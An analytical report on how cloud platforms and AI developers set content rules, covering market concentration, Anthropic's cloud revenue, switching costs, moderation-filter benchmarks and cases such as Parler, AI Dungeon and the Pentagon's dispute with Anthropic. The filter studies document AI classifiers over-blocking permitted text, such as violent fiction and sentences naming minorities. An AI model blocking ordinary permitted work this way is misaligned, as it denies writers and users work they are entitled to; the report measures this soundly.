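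The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found an even more concentrated market in the final report of its cloud investigation in July 2025. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on infrastructure services, and Google had 5 to 10 per cent. At the bottom of those ranges, the three contribute 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825 points, which exceeds the American threshold without counting any other provider. At the top, they contribute 3,300. Geography only partly explains the difference from Synergy's figures, because the CMA's cover a narrower category, raw computing and storage.

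The CMA also found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched cloud provider in a year. It blamed fees for moving data out and technical differences between the clouds. The CMA concluded that these barriers were harming competition, though low switching on its own could mean that customers are content.

That finding is more relevant to content rules than the index is. A platform with a modest market share can still be hard to leave for a customer that has spent five years building on it. But the CMA was studying whole computer systems, including databases and networks. The crime-fiction company may find it much easier to send its prompts to a different address than to move a whole system.

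### Market share and the strictest filter

Market share indicates how many customers a rule might reach if a platform imposed it, but not whether the platform has such a rule or whether customers have left it on. Of the three platforms, only Azure has its adjustable filters on by default for recent models, and Microsoft holds 19 of the platforms' combined 61 percentage points of market share.

AWS and Google, whose adjustable filters are off by default, take more than two-thirds of the spending on the three platforms. This weakens the claim that cloud platforms set everyone's content rules, at least through default filters. However, Microsoft may handle a much larger share of AI requests than of cloud spending, because for several years a company that wanted OpenAI's best models from one of the big clouds had to use Azure.

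### Who sells Claude

Anthropic's accounts give a more direct measure of how model use divides between clouds and a developer's own sales. The share of its revenue that came through Amazon's and Google's clouds rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. These figures appear in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese report on a confidential version of Anthropic's share-sale filing that Reuters had obtained. They are Anthropic's own numbers, though companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such documents.

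A little under half of Claude's 2025 revenue came from sales subject to Amazon's or Google's terms, while Anthropic's usage policy applied to all sales. This suggests that the developer's rules cover more of Claude's business than either cloud's rules do.

The two clouds' share of Anthropic's sales to companies that build applications was probably higher than 47 per cent. Anthropic's total includes $789 million from subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), and many subscribers are people using Anthropic's own apps. Usage fees brought in the other $3.8 billion. If all $2.16 billion of cloud sales were usage fees, the two clouds accounted for 57 per cent of those fees. The share is lower if Anthropic sold some subscriptions through the clouds.

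Anthropic counts the full price of a cloud sale as revenue and treats the cloud's cut as an expense. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Reuters estimates that the cut was $351 million in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Subtracting it from both cloud sales and total revenue would lower the clouds' share of Anthropic's revenue only slightly, from 47 to 43 per cent.

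Anthropic justifies its accounting method by describing itself as the principal in these sales, meaning that it sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service. This fits the view that the model developer is in charge and the cloud platform is only a sales channel. But Anthropic also benefits from reporting larger revenue, and on Bedrock, AWS runs the machines and reviews the traffic.

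Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of applications. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If either moved from a cloud to Anthropic's own interface, the revenue split would shift sharply, even if thousands of small companies did not move.

The 2025 split may also be out of date, and the share going through clouds could have risen or fallen a lot since then. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Microsoft now resells Claude as well.

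Anthropic may also not be typical. Google develops Gemini and sells it through its own cloud, so a customer who leaves Google Cloud for Google's developer interface still deals with Google.

### Who depends on whom

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, compete with it, sell its models and supply its computing. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo. Amazon and Google also collect customers' payments for Anthropic, and at the end of 2025, 60 per cent of what customers owed it was due to come through them.

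In its filing, Anthropic warned that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. It added that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which might influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its models. A cloud provider could use the same leverage to get a content rule changed. The change in arrangements for reviewing Fable traffic on Bedrock may be an example, although neither Anthropic nor Amazon has said so.

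Cloud platforms also depend on Anthropic. Many businesses want Claude, and a cloud that refused Anthropic's terms could lose them to a rival that accepted. Anthropic has less leverage over its own customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's long commitments to suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. Most of its large customers have no long-term contract, though a customer that switched would have to test its product again with another model.

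### The same model on several clouds

In late 2026, companies can rent Claude through AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, and AWS offers some of them on Bedrock, including GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the channels through which Anthropic and OpenAI reach corporate customers. Google sells Gemini on its own cloud and also hosts other companies' models, including the open-weight Llama and Qwen. By late 2025, Bedrock had 18 open-weight models that AWS managed for its customers, according to Omdia's count in Computer Weekly.

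Offering a model on several clouds gives each cloud less power over customers but doesn't reduce the developer's power. If AWS objects to the stabbing scene, the crime-fiction company can rent Claude from Google Cloud and keep most of its prompts. Switching wouldn't help if Anthropic objected, because Anthropic's policy and Claude's trained refusals apply on Google Cloud too.

A company can instead stay on AWS and replace Claude with a GPT model. Anthropic's ban on sex scenes then no longer applies, but the company must follow OpenAI's rules as well as AWS's acceptable use policy. A broad catalogue of models therefore reduces each developer's power and gives customers another reason to stay with their cloud platform.

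### What it costs to leave

For a small company, the cheapest way to leave a cloud platform is often to move only the model. The crime-fiction company could keep its website and customer list on AWS and send prompts to another cloud or directly to a model developer. Data fees would hardly matter, because a 100,000-word novel takes up less than a megabyte. At ten cents a gigabyte, the company could transfer a thousand novels for under ten cents.

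The main cost is labour. Someone has to adjust the software, rewrite prompts, test the new filter and read a second set of terms. A team of three might lose a few weeks to this, during which it makes no improvements its customers will notice. A big bank would spend more, but it has staff for this work.

Running a chatbot on two clouds at once gives some protection against suspension, since it can stay up on one if the other suspends it. But the company has to maintain and test both versions, and it may miss volume discounts by splitting its spending. It also has to obey both platforms' policies, and if it wants the chatbot to behave identically on both, it has to follow the stricter policy, which defeats part of the purpose of using two clouds.

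Running an open-weight model independently removes more of the rules but costs more. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, it costs about $14,600 a month whether anyone uses it or not. At $2 per million tokens, the same money would buy 7.3 billion tokens from a managed service. If the crime-fiction company has 2,000 customers who each use 100,000 tokens a month, it needs only 200 million tokens, which would cost $400. The server would cost more than 36 times as much, not including the wages of anyone who maintains it. Real prices vary, but a small company with light traffic will usually find it cheaper to use a managed service that shares machines among customers.

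Outside the big three, newer cloud companies, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips, though some also host open-weight models and charge by the token. CoreWeave, the best known, had more than $1.5 billion of cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its 2 per cent market share in the third quarter of 2026 implies that its quarterly revenue has since roughly doubled. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) lists Together AI among the other fast-growing companies. Together's usage policy was very short when Klyman examined it in 2024, so its customers may have fewer rules to follow.

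A lot of computing capacity is outside the big clouds. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, estimates that neoclouds and leading AI developers bought 44 per cent of the data-centre equipment that the chipmaker Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. The estimate combines neoclouds, which rent out machines, with developers that use machines for their own models, so much of that capacity may never be available to a company that wants to run one chatbot.

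Neoclouds also depend on a powerful supplier, Nvidia, which has been tightening the financing it offers them, according to Tunguz. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation. A small company that moves to a neocloud for its looser rules may have to move again if the host fails, or accept new rules if a larger company buys the host.

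## Tests of moderation filters

Moving to another cloud helps the crime-fiction company only if the new filter makes fewer mistakes, or at least different ones. Researchers can measure a filter's mistakes without seeing its code. They send it texts that people have labelled harmful or acceptable, and count how often its decision differs from the label. A false positive is an acceptable text that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it misses.

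### Five services and five million queries

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries drawn from four English datasets of hateful and acceptable text. The table shows results for two of the datasets: Civil Comments, which has fairly long comments and mostly explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which has more hate expressed through stereotypes and hints.

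| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: acceptable texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Jigsaw's Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

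Google's service missed almost no explicit hate, but it flagged more than half of the acceptable comments. All five services missed more hate in SBIC. Perspective's low false positive rate on Civil Comments may make it look more accurate than it is, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset.

Results for particular groups could be much worse than the averages. One dataset had 200 hateful and 200 acceptable sentences about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong.

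Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the name of a group was itself causing flags by replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their majority versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also read a sample of about 2,000 mistakes. Neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the wrong flags at four services, and 6 per cent at Perspective.

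Some of these apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. The researchers read the content that had supposedly been flagged wrongly and judged that between 2 and 13 per cent of it, depending on the service, was hateful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier, also reports that some of the classifier's apparent errors came from wrong labels and others from disagreements about policy.

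These services are also separate from the filters that come with a rented model. Amazon Comprehend is a different product from Bedrock Guardrails, and Azure Content Moderator is older than the Azure filter that sorts text into four severity levels. The main experiments gave consistent results when repeated in the summer of 2024, but Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose the dates of their models. A customer in late 2026 can't tell how much the services have changed since then.

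### Film plots and television violence

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to the crime-fiction company's situation. They sent five moderation systems 543,859 short texts, such as comments and tweets, and 23,722 texts more like those that generative AI handles, including summaries of films and television episodes. The systems were Perspective, Google's service, OpenAI's, Meta's Llama Guard, and Claude with Anthropic's instructions for moderating content. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode had an American age rating suitable for 13-year-olds.

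OpenAI's service wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the acceptable short texts but only 3 per cent of the acceptable generative AI texts. The corresponding rates were 20 and 6 per cent for Llama Guard, and 60 and 8 per cent for Claude. Tests that use social media posts may therefore overstate how often a filter would interrupt a story. But an encyclopaedia's summary of a murder is much tamer than the scene itself, so the lower rates may understate how often a filter would wrongly flag a novelist's work.

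The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring generative AI texts for each system. Violence was the most common theme for every system except Llama Guard, appearing in 24 to 32 of the 50 texts. Many were plots with shootings, action sequences or ghosts. These filters thus tend to get texts like the stabbing scene wrong.

Proebsting and colleagues also divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means that a filter wrongly flags texts about the group at the overall rate. For generative AI texts about men, OpenAI's flags produced a ratio of 5.05, which implies that OpenAI wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of these texts. Claude wrongly flagged about 25 per cent. Films about men may contain more fighting, so these ratios don't prove that the word "man" caused the flags.

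Texts about non-Christian religions scored worse on all five systems, even after the researchers accounted for text length and the other groups mentioned. Filters also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm. Google's results warrant more caution because its service scores text for topics such as religion, health and finance as well as for harm. The researchers used the highest score in any category, so a harmless story about a mosque could score badly just for being about religion.

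### Strict on one test, lenient on another

The same filter can look too strict or too lenient depending on the test. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers and finds that Google's open-weight ShieldGemma models wrongly block safe text far more often than they miss harmful text. But in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that one of these models, ShieldGemma 9B, balanced its errors best when they lowered the threshold for flagging text from the usual 0.5 to about 0.1, which suggests that it was missing too much harmful text at 0.5. The two teams used different texts and may have set up the models differently.

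A filter can also achieve a high catch rate by flagging nearly everything. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), one small general-purpose model scored 80.3 for safety but only 11.7 for avoiding over-sensitivity, because it treated so many harmless requests as harmful. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that all four specialised classifiers it covers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 33 per cent. It also reports that such classifiers can miss more harm of types they are not documented to cover. The classifiers in *Poly-Guard* (2025) caught an average of only 48 per cent of harmful social media texts.

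Retraining a filter to be more lenient can also make it miss more harmful content. *HaloGuard 2.0* describes an early experiment that relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false positive rate, but the share of harmful answers that the classifier caught fell by 17 percentage points, because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. Similarly, a filter trained only on acceptable stabbing scenes might start to allow advice on stabbing people. After the experiment, the HaloGuard developers paired each safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt.

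### Other languages and dialects

Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four main harm categories on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and advises customers to do their own testing.

Tasawong and colleagues tested filters in seven languages not on Microsoft's list: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For the general part of the test, they machine-translated 600 English examples, and bilingual speakers corrected the translations. For another part, native speakers wrote safe and harmful prompts about local subjects, such as festivals and public figures, in both English and their own language.

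The scores below combine the share of harmful text that a filter catches with the share of flagged text that is harmful. They average over all possible thresholds, and a perfect filter would score 100.

| Filter | General prompts, English | General prompts, Southeast Asian languages | Local subjects, English | Local subjects, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
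| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 86.6 | 75.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 |

All three filters did worse in languages other than English. OpenAI's score fell the most on general prompts but was still the highest of the three in the Southeast Asian languages. A company in Jakarta that uses Azure's or Google's filter might therefore gain from switching to OpenAI's, though the scores suggest it would gain slightly more by translating its prompts well into English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages for the filters overall. The average scores obscure this variation and don't measure how many acceptable requests Azure would block at its default threshold.

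A third part of the test used prompts about local taboos, and Azure scored only 37.6 in English and 30.2 in the other languages. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because the researchers counted ambiguous prompts as safe and this kind of score falls when harmful texts are rarer. Annotators also disagreed about the right answers, such as whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

Models' trained refusals vary between languages too. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models in 13 languages. In German, 14.3 per cent of replies were evasive or otherwise incomplete, compared with 24.9 per cent in Zulu. Some of these Zulu replies may reflect a model's poor grasp of the language more than caution about the subject.

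There is less evidence about dialects. Hartmann and colleagues attributed 5 to 7 per cent of wrong flags at four services, and 1 per cent at Google, to dialect, including African American English. These are shares of each service's wrong flags, so they don't measure how often a filter wrongly flags someone who writes in dialect. Google's share may be small only because its service wrongly flagged so much other text.

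### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 acceptable ones, so only about 9 per cent of its blocks are correct.

In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and w the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly flags, then:

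share of blocks that are correct = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)w)

The answer depends heavily on p. In the table, the filter's error rates are the same in every row.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests blocked | Acceptable requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
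| 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row resembles a typical test set, with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable texts. Such a set can make a filter's flags look far more reliable than they would be where harmful texts are rare. At Amazon Comprehend's error rates on Civil Comments, about 92 per cent of its flags would be correct in a balanced set, but only about 1 per cent would be correct if one comment in 1,000 were hateful.

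A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more acceptable ones. Suppose that 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. A lenient setting might catch 80 per cent of them and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would block 800 harmful requests and 999 acceptable ones, so 44 per cent of its blocks would be correct, but 200 harmful requests would get through. A stricter setting might catch 99 per cent and wrongly flag 5 per cent. It would let only 10 harmful requests through but would block 49,950 acceptable ones.

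A filter may be worth having even if nine out of ten of its blocks are wrong. In the original example, it still lets through 99 per cent of acceptable requests, and stopping 950 harmful requests may justify the wrong blocks if the harm is serious enough. But wrong blocks add up over a long session. If each of a novelist's 50 messages had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block would be 39 per cent. In practice, wrong blocks would probably fall mostly on people who write about violence, and rarely if ever on someone planning a holiday.

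Outside researchers can't do this calculation for a real cloud platform, because they don't see its live traffic and don't know how much of it is harmful. Even if they knew the number of blocks, somebody would have to read a sample to find out how many were correct. They also don't know which settings customers use. They can learn little about a company that has raised Azure's threshold by testing the default, and nothing about a Google Cloud customer who has left the adjustable filters off.

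### Do different filters fail on the same texts?

Separate error rates can't show whether filters fail on the same texts more often than chance would predict. On HateXplain, one of the datasets Hartmann and colleagues used, Google's service flagged 76.8 per cent of the acceptable posts and Microsoft's flagged 61.2 per cent. These rates add up to 138 per cent, so at least 38 per cent of the acceptable posts must have been flagged by both services. The overlap could be as high as 61 per cent. Independent errors would produce an overlap of 47 per cent, so the two services may have shared more mistakes than chance would predict, or fewer.

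*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement among three open classifiers on 308,308 sentences from the web. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Pair of classifiers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.34 |
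| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.30 |

Llama Guard probably differs from the others partly because it categorises harms differently. Among sentences that four older filters had passed, 69 per cent of Llama Guard's flags concerned privacy or intellectual property, while 75 per cent of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and how people are represented. A company that replaced one with the other would change its content rules as well as the errors its filter makes.

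Although the three classifiers can disagree about individual sentences, all of them flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people: 38 against 22 per cent for Llama Guard, 48 against 33 for MD-Judge, and 68 against 44 for Qwen3Guard. These sentences had already set off at least one older filter, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary text.

Kappa also counts the cases where two classifiers are both right. To judge the flags themselves, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences. The students would have kept 91.3 per cent of what the classifiers flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the classifiers disagreed, so this figure is not an error rate for all flags. The students were also deciding whether to remove a document, not whether a chatbot should produce it.

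Commercial services also disagree. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences, which combined stock phrases with the names of 125 groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 on average with Mistral's moderation service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. The gap matters less in practice because each average is above that service's threshold for flagging text, which is 0.63 for Mistral and about 0.40 for OpenAI.

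In Fasching and Lelkes's tests, positive sentences about white nationalists scored above 0.99 with Mistral's service and 0.02 with OpenAI's. One service would block such praise and the other would allow it, so one result must be wrong, whether or not the praise is acceptable. For most groups, positive sentences without slurs scored low on most systems. The tests covered only hate speech in English, so the results may not apply to violence or sexual content.

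A more recent test, *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), gave AI agents office tasks. Safeguards that suppliers run in front of their own models ended 10 of the 13,500 runs. Eight of the ten were on the same suspicious task, which Google's safeguards stopped for Gemini 4 and Anthropic's stopped for two Claude models. The safeguards stopped none of the harmless versions of the tasks, so the test can't show whether the two companies' safeguards wrongly block the same requests.

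## Cases in which cloud providers or model developers restricted customers

The table lists nine decisions since 2010 to cut off customers over content or use. Cloud platforms made four, model developers three and the US government two.

| Case | Who decided | What they did | Reason given | Notice | Where customers went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | AWS | Stopped hosting the site | WikiLeaks lacked rights to the content | None in public | Its former Swedish host |
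| Parler, 2021 | AWS | Suspended hosting | Violent posts | Several warnings, then about a day | A bare page on a Russian-owned service |
| AI Dungeon, 2021 | OpenAI | Demanded a content filter | Sexual content involving children | Very short | Its own models, then other suppliers |
| Project December, 2021 | OpenAI | Demanded changes, then ended access | Possible misuse | An email | Other models |
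| DeepSeek and Grok on Azure, 2025 | Microsoft | Altered or restricted models it was about to sell | Safety | Not applicable | The originals stayed available elsewhere |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Disabled some storage and AI services | Ban on mass surveillance | Six weeks of public review | Reportedly AWS |
| Military limits on Claude, 2026 | Anthropic | Refused to drop two usage limits | Autonomous weapons and surveillance | The limits were already in the contract | Tests of OpenAI, Google and xAI models |
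| Claude in defence work, 2026 | US government | Excluded Claude | Supply chain risk | An email, then up to 180 days to remove it | Other models, often on the same cloud |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US government | Barred access by foreign nationals | National security | About 90 minutes | Other models, until Fable returned |

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense appears twice because Anthropic made one decision and the government made another. Cloud platforms also have more cases than model developers in large part because the count includes three that have little to do with AI. Two of these concern websites, and the third mainly concerns recordings of phone calls. DeepSeek and Grok are the only cases in which a cloud platform restricted what an AI model could write.

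### Two websites that AWS stopped hosting

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, moved to Amazon's servers in 2010 after attackers had repeatedly flooded its site with traffic. It was releasing secret American diplomatic cables at the time. AWS removed its site on 1 December.

In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to remove WikiLeaks, and accused WikiLeaks of breaking several of AWS's terms. The German journalist Markus Beckedahl quotes the term Amazon gave as an example, which required customers to own or control the rights to what they stored. This was an odd choice, since American law gives the federal government no copyright in its own documents, though WikiLeaks could hardly claim to control the rights to them either.

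Senator Joe Lieberman called Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks "the right decision" and urged every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it too, in remarks that PBS published. WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying about its reasons, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). If WikiLeaks was right, the removal was the proxy censorship that Kreimer describes, rather than Amazon applying its own contract, as the company claimed.

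WikiLeaks returned almost immediately to its earlier Swedish host, Bahnhof, as eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* (2010) describes, but it lost Amazon's capacity to withstand attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks evicted from Amazon servers* calls the European hosts more vulnerable.

Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. AWS had told Parler several times that its users' posts violated the acceptable use policy, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Parler didn't deny this but said it was working on the problem. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night.

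Parler asked a federal court in Seattle for an injunction ordering AWS to restore service, claiming that AWS had violated antitrust law, broken their contract and interfered with Parler's business. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host "the kind of abusive, violent content at issue in this case" (quoted in *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*). The ruling did not settle whether AWS had broken the contract. Parler could still pursue its lawsuit, but had to operate without AWS in the meantime.

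Rosenblatt's *Parler loses early legal battle* (2021) reports that two weeks after the riot, Parler had only a bare-bones page on a Russian-owned service. Parler reportedly had 15 million accounts, and a site of that size needs far more computing than a collection of documents does. According to Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler*, Parler argued that Amazon's refusal had made other hosts unwilling to take it. If so, one platform's refusal can lead its competitors to refuse the same customer, even if their written policies differ.

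### AI Dungeon and the rushed filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what the hero does and a language model writes what happens next. In early 2021 its maker, Latitude, got all its models from OpenAI.

Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it discovered players were publishing stories that sexualised children and raised the matter with OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to ban such stories. Latitude agreed with the ban. According to Latitude, OpenAI then let it either build its own filter very quickly or use OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Utah Business reports instead that the stories already violated OpenAI's terms, which would mean that OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule.

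Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling players. The filter flagged many innocent stories, and an automated system banned some players by mistake. Latitude's staff also read players' private stories, because OpenAI required manual checks. The game sometimes produced banned content itself, because both OpenAI's underlying model and the training data Latitude had used to customise it contained unsafe material. As a result, some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

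Nobody in this dispute defended the banned stories. The over-blocking resulted from the short deadline and the threat behind it, since Latitude believed that "the risk of getting shut down was real". A model developer can therefore cause over-blocking even with a rule that everyone accepts, if it gives a small customer too little time to enforce it.

By August, OpenAI and Latitude had arranged for requests that set off OpenAI's filter to go to one of Latitude's own models instead of stopping the game, according to Techdirt. Latitude stopped manual moderation the same month. It later replaced OpenAI as its main model supplier and now uses several suppliers. Latitude had promised players from the start that it would keep allowing violence and consensual adult content, according to a Wired report held by the AI Incident Database, and leaving OpenAI made this easier.

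Other services offer some of the banned activity. Fortune describes websites that offer sexual role-play involving minors as part of an "uncensored" AI market, which Meta's release of Llama accelerated. OpenAI could block such role-play on its own models but could not restrict the use of Llama, which anyone could download.

### Project December

OpenAI's other well-known dispute of 2021 was with Jason Rohrer, a game designer who had used its GPT-3 model to build Project December, a site where visitors could make their own chatbots. One visitor made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. Rohrer himself made a friendly chatbot called Samantha.

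OpenAI told Rohrer either to dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or to shut it down, according to Futurism. On 1 September he announced in a post, which NDTV reproduces, that he had received "Samantha's death sentence" by email. He lost the GPT-3 version of Samantha, but Project December continued with other models.

A columnist for The Next Web (2021) called Rohrer's Project December "snake oil" and saw nothing wrong with OpenAI declining to support it. This criticism has some merit, since a bereaved person could easily be harmed by talking to an imitation of the dead. But OpenAI's reported objection to Project December was about what somebody might do, whereas it acted against Latitude over stories that players had already written.

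Latitude, a company with many players, negotiated a compromise, while Rohrer did not. This is only weak support for Kreimer's prediction that small customers fare worse, because Rohrer showed little interest in compromising. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing in 2021 but had no visible role in either case. OpenAI wrote the rule, objected and threatened to end the service.

### Phone calls stored on Azure

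On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms already prohibited this use.

In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. It had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. Smith said Microsoft had reviewed its own financial records, emails and internal documents. It had not opened the ministry's files, because it had promised customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. He acknowledged that the Guardian's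 sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

The contract had banned mass surveillance all along, but Microsoft learned of the alleged violation from a newspaper. This is consistent with Heim and colleagues' account of how little a supplier of raw computing can see of its customers' activity, though the provider of a managed model service could see more.

The suspension may also have come too late to have much effect. The unit seems to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the Guardian's story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. If the sources were right, the unit had to do some engineering work and lost the services it had built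 on Azure.

Microsoft cut off specific uses but kept the ministry as a customer. Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied it with other products, including for military purposes. This approach is fairer to the rest of the ministry, whose cybersecurity work Microsoft wanted to continue, but Microsoft has to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones even though it won't read the customer's files.

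### Models that Microsoft changed before selling them

A cloud platform can also restrict a model before any customer uses it. Microsoft added the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to Azure in January 2025. In May, Microsoft president Brad Smith told a US Senate hearing that the company had changed the model to remove harmful side effects. He didn't say whether these were security flaws, Chinese propaganda or something else.

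The same month, Microsoft began selling Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. TechCrunch described the Azure version as considerably more locked down than the Grok on Musk's social network, X. Azure's content filter or different standing instructions could explain some of that difference, without any change to the model.

These are the clearest examples of a cloud platform imposing its own idea of harm on AI output, but they are mild, because customers could still download the original DeepSeek or buy xAI's version of Grok from xAI. The practice isn't universal. Google had apparently left Qwen's refusals about Tiananmen in place when The Future of Free Speech tested the model.

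Unlike Parler, which knew that AWS had suspended it, a company that rents an altered model would find this kind of control hard to detect. It sees only somewhat different answers, and it would have to test the same prompts on the original model to notice the change.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, an Anthropic customer, tried to make the company drop two contractual prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had kept both when it loosened its terms for national security work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute, based on a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave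 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply chain risk, and Anthropic got the notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

This put the cloud platforms in an awkward position, because they sold Claude and also worked for the Pentagon. The scope of the ban was unclear. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's view that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon, according to CNN. Google and Amazon reached similar conclusions. Amazon kept Claude on both Bedrock and GovCloud, its separate cloud for government work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google,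 AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

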